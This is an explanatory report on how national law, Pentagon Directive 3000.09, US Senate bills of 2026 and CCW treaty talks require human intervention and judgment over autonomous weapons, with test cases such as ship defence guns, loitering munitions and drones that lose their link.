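# Human-intervention requirements for autonomous weapons in national defence law and the rules made under it

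## Autonomous weapons and the layers of rules that govern them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Engaging a target means applying force to it. Navies have relied on such weapons since the 1980s, mainly guns that aim at and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could. Drone makers are now building weapons that search for targets on land, including people.

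Some countries' laws and bills require that a human be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon's use of force, that its operator understand what it is doing, and that forces use it within their rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom they may use force. Legislators tend to write these duties broadly and leave the detail to subordinate rules, which are the regulations, directives, standards, manuals and orders that officials and officers make under a statute. A duty to "be able to intervene" can therefore require different things of a crew, depending on how the weapon works and which of these documents defines the phrase.

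### Who selects the target

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differ in whether a human chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant, once activated, to engage only targets or specific target groups that a human has already selected. In the usual example, a pilot selects an aircraft and fires a homing missile, which then steers itself and detonates. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person chose the aircraft, even though much of the process is automated. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict (the international law on the conduct of war), makes a similar distinction. Under the definition in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, neither self-navigation nor "locking on" to a pre-defined target makes a weapon autonomous.

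The operator of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target. Once someone has switched the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflections, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. This does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons. The ICRC's main concern is that the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The user's judgement covers a kind of object, over a whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active, rather than one particular object.

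An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it work and stop an engagement. It still counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous because the weapon, not the operator, selects the target.

Military writers often describe these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A human *in* the loop must act before an engagement can go ahead, which roughly fits semi-autonomous weapons. A human *on* the loop supervises the weapon and can stop an engagement. When the human is *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets and nobody is in a position to stop it. These terms are useful shorthand, but they don't specify how long the human has to intervene, so an operator with two seconds to object and one with two minutes are both "on the loop".

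The definitions are unclear about what counts as "specific target groups". A platoon of tanks that an operator has watched on video is plainly a group that a human selected. "Any tank of this type inside this twenty-kilometre box" is closer to a description, and the weapon finds the tanks that fit it. Diplomats have argued over this point under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), expressly stated that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

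The experts' final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal result "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), identifies a problem with the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to functional integration, which tied the components to the weapon they served. In a modern network, one sensor may find a candidate target, another node may validate it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody can then say in advance which combination of machines is "the weapon". This also matters for national law, because a duty to be able to intervene in a weapon's use of force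 presupposes that someone knows which machines make up the weapon.

### Three test cases

The duty to keep a human able to intervene is hard to meet for different reasons with a ship's close-in gun, a loitering munition and an attack drone that has lost its radio link.

The close-in gun is a radar-guided cannon that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at anything that approaches as a missile would. An operator usually supervises it, and the ICRC notes that users of human-supervised guns of this kind can cancel or suspend an attack. However, a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last five kilometres in about 17 seconds, and the gun can reach it for only part of that time. An operator who already knows that a friendly helicopter is nearby can hold fire, but can hardly assess each engagement as it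 arises. The risk to people is lower than it could be, because missiles carry no crew and there are few bystanders on the open sea.

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. A unit might send one to search the countryside for a class of vehicle, such as mobile air-defence radars. The munition is semi-autonomous if it sends back video and waits for the operator to approve a particular vehicle, and autonomous if it dives at the first match. The airframe and warhead may be identical in both modes, so a rule that sorts weapons by model will not distinguish between them. In autonomous mode, the strike may come an hour after launch, so the operator needs to know beforehand how the munition reacts to a decoy, a wreck or a civilian lorry with a similar outline.

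An operator flies the attack drone by video link. If the enemy jams the link, the drone's next action depends on how it was programmed before take-off. It may turn for home or destroy itself. It may carry on towards the vehicle that the operator had already marked, in which case it is still semi-autonomous even though nobody can call it back. Or it may look for another vehicle of the same type, which makes it an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. The ability to intervene therefore does not depend only on the type of weapon. A semi-autonomous drone without a link is harder to stop than an autonomous gun with a sailor beside it. The GGE on LAWS draft would have had states ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation. Under that wording, a state could apparently meet the standard with a self-destruct timer and no working link.

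### Reported attacks in Ukraine and the state of the treaty talks

Armed forces have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of the weapons in service in real time and can intervene. Reports from Ukraine describe attacks that depart from this pattern. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts a 2024 attack in which a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". In July 2026 a Russian drone with experimental AI guidance killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station,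 but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Forensic analysts found that it had flown with no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

The claim about Bakhmut rests on the word of a drone maker. In Zaporizhzhia the drone seems to have killed people because it struck a building, which looks more like a navigation failure than a wrong choice of target, and a semi-autonomous drone might have crashed in the same way. But nobody could have stopped it, and a duty of human intervention is supposed to prevent that situation. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that once a drone is out of contact, the only evidence for blaming people is the choices they made before launch, and that in this case they had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim.

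No binding treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict applies to them, and states have argued for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) about whether to add to it. The experts' September 2026 report is the closest they have come to agreeing on new rules. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the experts, told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements include a requirement of human judgement and control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Citing the Washington Post, Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reports that American and Russian diplomats had already forced several safeguards out of the text on the last day of the talks, including requirements that these systems work predictably and reliably and that a human review targets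 identified by an AI system before any strike.

States also interpret what was left differently. Russia's delegate told the United Nations meeting that each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of human control. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate warned against "a myriad of national approaches". In a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

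The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not authorise treaty negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a mandate, and the United States and Russia both objected (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing law already covers the subject. Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding until the drafting is done. The Swiss president of the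 conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear, immediate negotiating mandate.

For at least two more years, any specific duty to ensure that a human can stop autonomous weapons will have to come from each state's own laws, policies and orders.

### From treaty to order

The table sets out the layers from the top down. The time scales are rough and vary between countries.

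| Layer | Who makes it | Who can change it, and how fast | Public? | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by negotiation and ratification | The states that are parties; years | Yes | The state owes reparation; courts may try individuals for war crimes |
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature; months to years | Yes, apart from classified annexes | Hearings or a loss of funds; prosecution only where the statute creates an offence |
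| Regulation or ministerial directive | The defence minister or a deputy | The same office; weeks to months | Usually | Officials withhold approval of the weapon or discipline staff |
| Technical and test standards | Engineering and test offices | The office that owns the standard; often years, but faster for changes to suit one weapon | Standards often, test results seldom | The weapon fails acceptance, or the contractor has to fix it |
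| Doctrine and training | The armed services and joint staffs | The same staffs; months to years | Doctrine mostly, tactical manuals seldom | Retraining or loss of a qualification; seldom an offence in itself |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders | The same authorities; days or hours | Rarely | Discipline or court-martial |
| Commander's order | The commander of the unit or ship | That commander or a superior; at once | Rarely | Court-martial for disobedience, though nobody need obey a clearly unlawful order |

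A lower layer of rules can be stricter than a higher one, but not more permissive. Rules of engagement can forbid automatic fire in a crowded strait even if the statute and directive both permit it, but a captain's order cannot legalize something the statute forbids.

In the example of the ship's gun, more detailed rules and decisions give the broad legal wording its content. A statute might require only that an operator be able to stop the gun. A directive would add which official must approve it, and on what evidence. An engineering standard could set how quickly the gun must cease fire after someone presses the control, and test staff would measure whether it does. Instructors decide how many drills a sailor completes before standing watch. The rules of engagement specify in which waters and under what threat the captain may choose automatic mode, and the captain's order specifies when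 the crew turns the switch. A citizen can read the statute and probably the directive, but whether the sailor could have stopped the gun in time depends mostly on the more detailed rules and decisions.

The consequences of breaking these rules also vary. In the United States, a sailor who ignores an order to cease fire commits an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A department that buys a gun its crew cannot stop in time may have broken a directive or a statute, but the likely results are a delayed programme or an uncomfortable hearing. Officials may also have issued a waiver beforehand, which is a recorded decision by a named official to set a requirement aside in a particular case.

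The speed at which a rule can change matters most where a country keeps its main rule in a directive. Congress can regularly change the law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly statute that sets US defence policy and authorises spending, but any change needs votes in both chambers. Changing a directive takes only a signature, and US law exempts military functions from the public notice and comment that most other federal regulations go through. A government can easily reopen a rule such as Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In June 2026, Tan reports, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. By late September the government had published no new version.

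## Who sets the requirement in the United States: Congress, the Defense Department and commanders

No general US statute in force on 8 December 2026 required that a human be able to stop an autonomous weapon. The closest equivalent is a sentence in Defense Department Directive 3000.09 that requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department wrote that sentence, interprets it and can delete it. In 2026 several members of Congress tried to put a version of it into statute, and in June a Senate committee added one to its draft of the annual defence act.

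### The directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version on 21 November 2012. It let familiar weapons, such as homing missiles and supervised guns that defend a ship or base, go through the ordinary purchasing process. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, had to approve anything more autonomous, once before development and again before fielding (issuing the weapon to units). The department could therefore build an autonomous loitering munition if those three officials agreed. The first version did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot, although people often describe it as doing one or the other.

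Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, signed the current version on 25 January 2023. It kept the key words of the sentence on human judgment, and much of the rest was routine updating. The definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator", which changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The reviewing offices changed because Congress had since split the Pentagon's acquisition office in two, and the vice chairman took over the chairman's role in the review. Hicks also set up a working group to advise the reviewers and added a duty to follow the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI.

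The list of weapons exempt from senior review also grew. It now includes supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and supervised defences some distance from the base they protect. A supervised gun that guards a drone boat no longer needs approval from three senior officials. This exemption may well be sensible, since few people are at risk when a gun fires at missiles over an empty boat. The change required one official's signature and no vote in Congress.

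The directive has force because title 10 of the United States Code, the part of federal law on the armed forces, gives the Secretary of Defense authority over the whole department. Programme managers and admirals must obey it. It also binds the Secretary, but only until the Secretary or the deputy signs a different one, which the President can order them to do. American courts hold agencies to their own binding regulations until the agencies change them, but they seldom extend this to internal military policy. It is also hard to identify anyone who could sue over a weapon's design.

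The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, did not reissue the directive that year. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the department missed the September deadline.

### What Congress had enacted

Congress has known about the directive for years and has mostly asked for information about it. Congress's main provisions on the subject are in three successive defence acts, each of which became law in the December before the year in its title.

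Section 251 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days after changing Directive 3000.09. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must report each waiver of the directive to the defence committees, with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The 2026 act also calls for a strategy on advanced AI that includes guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", in the wording that LawAI reproduces, but this provision does not require any weapon to be built differently.

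Under the notice rule, Congress may learn of a change only after it has taken effect. If a Secretary deleted the human-judgment sentence on 1 March, the change would take effect that day, and the committees might not hear of it until the end of the month. They could hold a hearing in April and write the sentence into the next NDAA, which usually becomes law in December. The President, who may have ordered the change, would have to sign that act, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. In the meantime, the services could approve weapons under the new text for about nine months.

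The waiver rule is weak in a different way, because it applies only while the directive still contains the requirement being waived. An official who lets one munition skip a review has to tell Congress why, but a Secretary who abolishes the review for all munitions has issued no waiver and only has to notify Congress of the policy change.

These provisions are still useful, because without them legislators might learn of a new weapon or a rewritten directive from the newspapers. They also show that Congress was willing to cite the directive by number in a statute. But they did not require legislators to decide how much human control is enough, and the department could meet all these duties by sending a document to a committee.

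### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 a contract dispute drew public attention to the gap. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and the department pressed Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

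Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, but did not claim that such weapons are always wrong. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use the model for either purpose, and that a supplier could not dictate how the armed forces operate within the law. When Hegseth's deadline passed on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court in March.

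The Pentagon had a reasonable point that a software company should not set a country's rules on the use of force. One company's refusal also binds nobody else, so the department can buy from a competitor. But "any lawful use" was a weaker limit than it sounded. The law of armed conflict applied, as it does to every weapon, but no statute prohibited autonomous weapons, and the specific American limits on them were in Directive 3000.09. A promise to stay within the law was therefore largely a promise that the department would follow its own policy, which it could change.

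OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the same time, seems to have noticed the problem. The contract language it published cites the directive by its January 2023 date. OpenAI maintained that the department would have to follow that version even if it later issued a looser one. Lawyers cite a dated version to fix the terms of a rule that the other party can rewrite, and here the terms stay fixed for as long as the contract lasts. Some of the bills that followed also cite a dated version.

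### The bills of June 2026

Four Senate bills from the first days of June 2026 show how differently Congress could write the requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) mentions them along with a fifth proposal, from Senator Elissa Slotkin. Nearly all the sponsors were Democrats, while Republicans held the Senate majority.

Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which she introduced on 2 June, is the strictest. It would not let the department "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon outside a short list of exceptions. Most of these come from the directive, including supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed ships, and non-lethal weapons for use against objects. The directive excuses these categories from senior review, while the bill would make them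 almost the only autonomous weapons the department could have. Gillibrand left out the 2023 exemption for guarding uncrewed vehicles and added one for intercepting surface-to-air missiles.

Under this bill, the ship's gun would stay legal if the Secretary certified it, but an autonomous loitering munition would be illegal. Even a munition whose crew approves every target could be illegal, because the exception for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon with a mode intended for autonomous operation. The maker would have to remove that mode, and an instruction to leave it switched off would not be enough.

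Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill from 4 June, would require the Secretary to ensure that the department designs and employs its weapons under a standard of ultimate human responsibility. A commander or operator must be able to understand, supervise and stop the system and ensure that it complies with the law. The bill bans no category of weapon. Because Congress would set the standard in law, the Pentagon could not redefine it by editing a directive. In practice, though, the department would still decide much of what the standard requires, because the detailed design duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and those on supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A loitering munition that hunts without supervision could enter service if the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, the Director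 of Operational Test and Evaluation, certified that it met the act.

Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, from 8 June, defines its terms more carefully. It settles the argument about "specific target groups" by listing examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excluding general classes, such as a model of tank. An operator who tells a munition to attack "any tank of this type" inside a twenty-kilometre box has therefore not selected a target group, and the munition is autonomous. The bill also counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the usual phrase is "select and engage". Read literally, the "or" would cover a system that only identifies targets and leaves the rest to a crew. Such a system also fits the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, so a court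 or a Pentagon lawyer would have to decide how to classify it.

The duties Schiff proposes would apply only to weapons that use artificial intelligence to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets or courses of action. An older ship's gun that follows fixed rules for speed and heading might not be covered, even though it fires by itself. The autonomous munition would remain legal if three senior officials approved it, much as under the directive. But if it lost its radio link, it could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. That would rule out its most obvious military use, searching for targets where the enemy is jamming communications.

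The bill that most influenced the committee came from Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence appropriations, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would add a permanent section 4577 to title 10. It opens with a policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, under continuous and rigorous human oversight. It then puts much of the directive into statute, including the human-judgment phrase and the two-stage review. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would carry out the review, instead of the three officials who now do it jointly, and would consult the vice chairman before fielding.

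The Coons–Reed bill has broad exceptions. It exempts supervised guns that shoot at incoming missiles from its main duties, including the duty to keep a way for a human to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. Directive 3000.09 would still cover these guns, but the Pentagon could withdraw that protection. Another exception covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Secretary could use it after reviewing the weapon and finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would then have to notify the defence committees, and the exception would hold only if none of them objected within 30 days.

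That last condition may not be a strong check. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule the executive only through legislation, which both chambers must pass and present to the President. Congress has kept writing committee vetoes into statutes, but administrations have tended to treat them as requests for consultation. A Secretary could therefore hear the objection and field the weapon anyway. The bill's separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply, because the exceptions do not cover it. However, the bill sorts weapons into two levels of risk without specifying how much judgment each level requires.

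### Fixed versions and "successor" rules

How a statute refers to a departmental rule affects who controls what the statute requires. The Coons–Reed bill cites Pentagon directives on weapons purchases and the law of war "or successor directive", so if the department rewrites one of them, the statutory duty changes too. This keeps the law up to date without Congress having to amend it whenever an office changes its name, but it also lets the department alter part of what the statute requires by signing a new directive.

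Schiff's bill takes the opposite course with the department's ethical principles for AI and its 2022 plan for carrying them out. It defines both documents "as in effect on January 1, 2025", shortly before the second Trump administration began. A later Secretary could publish weaker principles, but weapons would still have to be consistent with the old ones. Another clause requires the department to publish revisions 30 days before they take effect, but it is unclear what legal effect a revision would have. Relying on fixed versions also preserves any mistakes in them, and the June 2022 plan predates most of the AI models that the armed forces now want to use.

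All four bills copy or adapt parts of Directive 3000.09 rather than cite it as the continuing standard for human judgment. Enactment would put those words in statute, so a Secretary could no longer delete them. "Appropriate levels" would be as open to interpretation in title 10 as it is in the directive, and the same officials would apply it. Neither Kelly's bill nor the Coons–Reed bill creates a criminal offence or a right to sue, so enforcement would still depend on the department's reviewers and on Congress's control of funding.

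### From the committee bill to the December texts

The Senate Armed Services Committee considered its defence bill in closed session on 9 and 10 June. It voted 18–9 to send the bill to the full Senate and reported it as S. 4784 on 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The committee's Republican majority had accepted the framework on autonomous weapons into the basic draft. The Arms Control Association found that the language largely followed Coons and Reed and included substantial parts of a bill that Kelly had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) covers Kelly's contribution.

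The combined text sets two standards. The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase, and ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", Kelly's phrase. The Arms Control Association notes that the older phrase has lacked a clear definition, and that the framework tries to supply one by listing features such as supervision, a means of intervention, monitoring data and records. The framework would also write the directive's review process into law. The combined text leaves out Gillibrand's general ban. It accepts lethal autonomous weapons and encourages the Pentagon to use more of them, subject to conditions.

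Progress after that was slow. The Senate majority leader moved to take up S. 4784 on 24 June, and LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists another such motion on 27 July as the last action. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to include strong safeguards on military AI in the final act.

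On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it described as negotiated language, based on its own bill and the one the House had passed. The House published a text the same day, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The title of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) suggests that negotiations were not quite over.

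The House text's titles on procurement and research include sections on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and a plan and report on reconnaissance formations built around drones. The headings of these sections deal with equipment and planning rather than human judgment. The Senate committee's announcement does not list the provisions that survived, and negotiators often drop or rewrite a measure that began in one chamber's committee. The June framework is therefore good evidence of what a majority of that committee would accept, but not of what the final act will contain. On 8 December neither text had become law, and both chambers still had to pass the same wording and send it to the President.

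### Nuclear launch

A ban on letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon has had wider support than any other limit on military autonomy. Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican among them, proposed such a ban in 2023. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA then included a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. A statement of policy sets out what Congress expects of officials, but it is weaker than a prohibition.

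The Senate committee's bill would go further and forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Its effect would depend on where the decision begins. For example, an AI system might classify sensor readings as an incoming attack, and another program might list targets for a response. If the President had a few minutes to read both and then chose an option, a human would have made the decision and the clause would be satisfied, even if everything the President knew came from software.

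Gillibrand's bill would have covered part of this, because it forbids AI in the selection of nuclear targets as well as in the execution of a launch. The committee left out the targeting ban. Schiff's bill instead forbids the department to use AI to remove a human from actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". That wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for those actions. In the example above, the department could still use software to read the sensors, but the software's conclusion would have to go through a person before reaching the President.

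One argument for the narrower clause is that early-warning systems already depend on computers, and a broad ban on AI in targeting might stop planners from using tools that make a nuclear plan less destructive. Legislators can also agree on "a human decides" much more easily than on which of the many steps before a decision are critical. But the clause prohibits something the Pentagon has repeatedly said it does not intend to do, and it does not address the more likely problem of a President who relies on a wrong machine assessment.

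### What remains with commanders

The directive leaves open how a particular crew uses a particular weapon on a given day, and so would the bills. The directive requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, to use these weapons in ways that fit their design, testing, operator training and approval. An admiral cannot leave a gun that the department approved for supervised use running with nobody at the console, but can set stricter rules than the directive does.

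For a loitering munition, the commander's choices may matter more than any provision of title 10. Reviewers in Washington can approve a munition for use against mobile radars. The commander then decides whether to send it over open desert or farmland, how large an area it may search, and for how long. These choices determine how many civilian lorries it is likely to encounter. Schiff's bill would require the department to name an accountable commander for "each engagement or class of engagements", but would still leave the size of the search area to military judgment.

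Congress could try to regulate how commanders use these weapons, though its constitutional authority is less certain the closer a law comes to directing combat. The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and to make rules for their government and regulation, and it makes the President commander in chief. Congress clearly has the power to forbid the purchase of a weapon, but a President might well resist a law prescribing when a captain turns a switch, arguing that it directs a military campaign. Requirements on design, testing and training avoid most of that conflict, which may be one reason the 2026 bills rely on them so heavily.

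The table is current as of 8 December 2026. The Senate committee's June framework would move several of these duties into statute, but it had not become law by then.

| Duty | Layer that states it | Layer that gives it content | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow appropriate levels of human judgment over force | Directive 3000.09; statute under the June framework | Senior reviews of each weapon, then design and test standards | The Secretary or deputy; only Congress could remove the duty once it was in statute |
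| Keep a means of stopping a supervised weapon | Directive 3000.09; statute under the June framework | Engineering requirements, tests and crew drills | The Secretary for the duty; engineering offices and the services for the details |
| Ensure that operators understand the system | Directive 3000.09; statute under the June framework | Interface standards, manuals and training courses | The Secretary for the duty; the services for the training |
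| Use the weapon within the law of armed conflict | Treaties, customary law and federal criminal law | Legal reviews, military manuals and commanders' orders | States for treaties, Congress for criminal law, the department for manuals |
| Use the weapon within the rules of engagement | Directive 3000.09 and military orders; statute under the June framework | The rules of engagement and the commander's order | The President, the Secretary and commanders, within their authority |
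| Keep a human decision over nuclear launch | A policy statement in the fiscal 2025 NDAA and executive policy; a statutory ban under the June framework | Nuclear command procedures, mostly classified | Congress for the statute; the President for the procedures |
| Tell Congress about changes, deployments and waivers | The NDAAs for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Notices and reports from the department | Congress |

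## Human intervention and human judgment: what the words require

A sailor who presses the cease-fire control on a ship's gun has intervened in its use of force. An admiral who ruled a week earlier that crews may switch the gun to automatic at sea but not in harbour has exercised judgment over its use. Both decisions affect whether the gun fires, but only the sailor's comes during an attack. Laws, bills and treaty proposals use five main standards for human involvement, and the admiral's decision alone would meet most of them in at least some cases.

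Human intervention is an act by which a person authorises, changes or stops a weapon's use of force. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, the legal scholar McFarland uses the term similarly, for the "direct" work of operating a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling the trigger. McFarland separates this work from the much wider system of control around a weapon, which includes legal reviews, training, rules of engagement and target vetting.

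A law that requires human intervention needs to define that intervention. If a person must authorise each engagement, the weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous. If a person only needs a means of stopping the weapon, it can fire unless someone stops it. A close-in gun in automatic mode with a working cease-fire control meets the second requirement but not the first.

A human act also does not prove that anyone decided to shoot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, cites an accident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a missile could launch only after a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and either did not know or did not remember that the order would trigger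 an automatic engagement. The launchers fired, and their missiles brought down a second friendly aircraft.

### Human judgment and human control

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires only that a weapon's design "allow" appropriate levels of human judgment over "the use of force", which is broader than judgment over each target. The glossary does not define "appropriate", though it defines minor terms such as "operating state".

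The directive therefore does not fix a moment at which a human must act. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. A commander who chooses a type of target, an area and a time limit before launch may have exercised enough judgment for the weapon to fire without a further human act. If a further act were always required, the directive's procedure for approving autonomous weapons would have no purpose.

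American diplomats defend the vagueness as deliberate. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), they argue that the right amount of judgment varies with the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A counter-drone gun under heavy attack may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition over a city. This argument is reasonable, since no single number of seconds or button presses would suit both. But the vagueness makes a breach hard to identify. When senior officials approve a munition, they are in practice finding that its level of judgment is appropriate, and outsiders have no published threshold against which to check that finding. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase and missing a chance to clarify it.

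The directive's wording on human judgment may change. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations and said that changing it would have been very significant. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders a yearly review of the directive after the overdue first update, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, another think tank. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the department, Gallego warned against a revision that curtails commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment.

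The directive sets a firmer standard in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon. Such a weapon must let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. A weapon without this ability is not illegal, but it does not qualify for the exemption from senior review given to supervised guns.

The definition sets a limit on damage rather than on the number of shots fired. Guns of this kind can fire about 75 rounds a second, so if an operator takes one second to react, the gun fires about 75 more rounds before it stops. That might be acceptable if the rounds fell into an empty sea, but plainly not if they hit a helicopter.

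One of the ethical principles that the directive applies to weapons with AI calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle does not require a person to have this ability, so software that shuts the weapon down might satisfy it.

At the expert group's session in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding requirement of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", from a weapon's design to its use. States have not agreed on a definition of either phrase. The American standard requires judgment, which can end at launch, while control suggests that the weapon keeps responding to human decisions. A commander who carefully plans a strike using a munition with no radio exercises judgment but has very little control once the munition is in the air.

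States would disagree about whether a weapon that fires without a further human act can meet this standard. A government that wants a person to approve every target would say it cannot. However, "context-appropriate" leaves room for a supervised gun that shoots at missiles, and possibly for much more, so it is almost as flexible as "appropriate levels". The United States objects partly to the word "control" itself. In March its delegation rejected "human control" and, as the Lieber Institute reports, offered "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith depends on a person's state of mind, so a commander could meet that test even if the weapon then did something nobody wanted.

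### The standards in the Senate bills

Kelly's bill describes ultimate human responsibility as "informed human agency", which includes the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force. The bill's design clauses call for mechanisms that work "during mission execution". These clauses go further than the directive's main sentence, because decisions made before launch would not satisfy a duty to provide a means of intervening during the mission.

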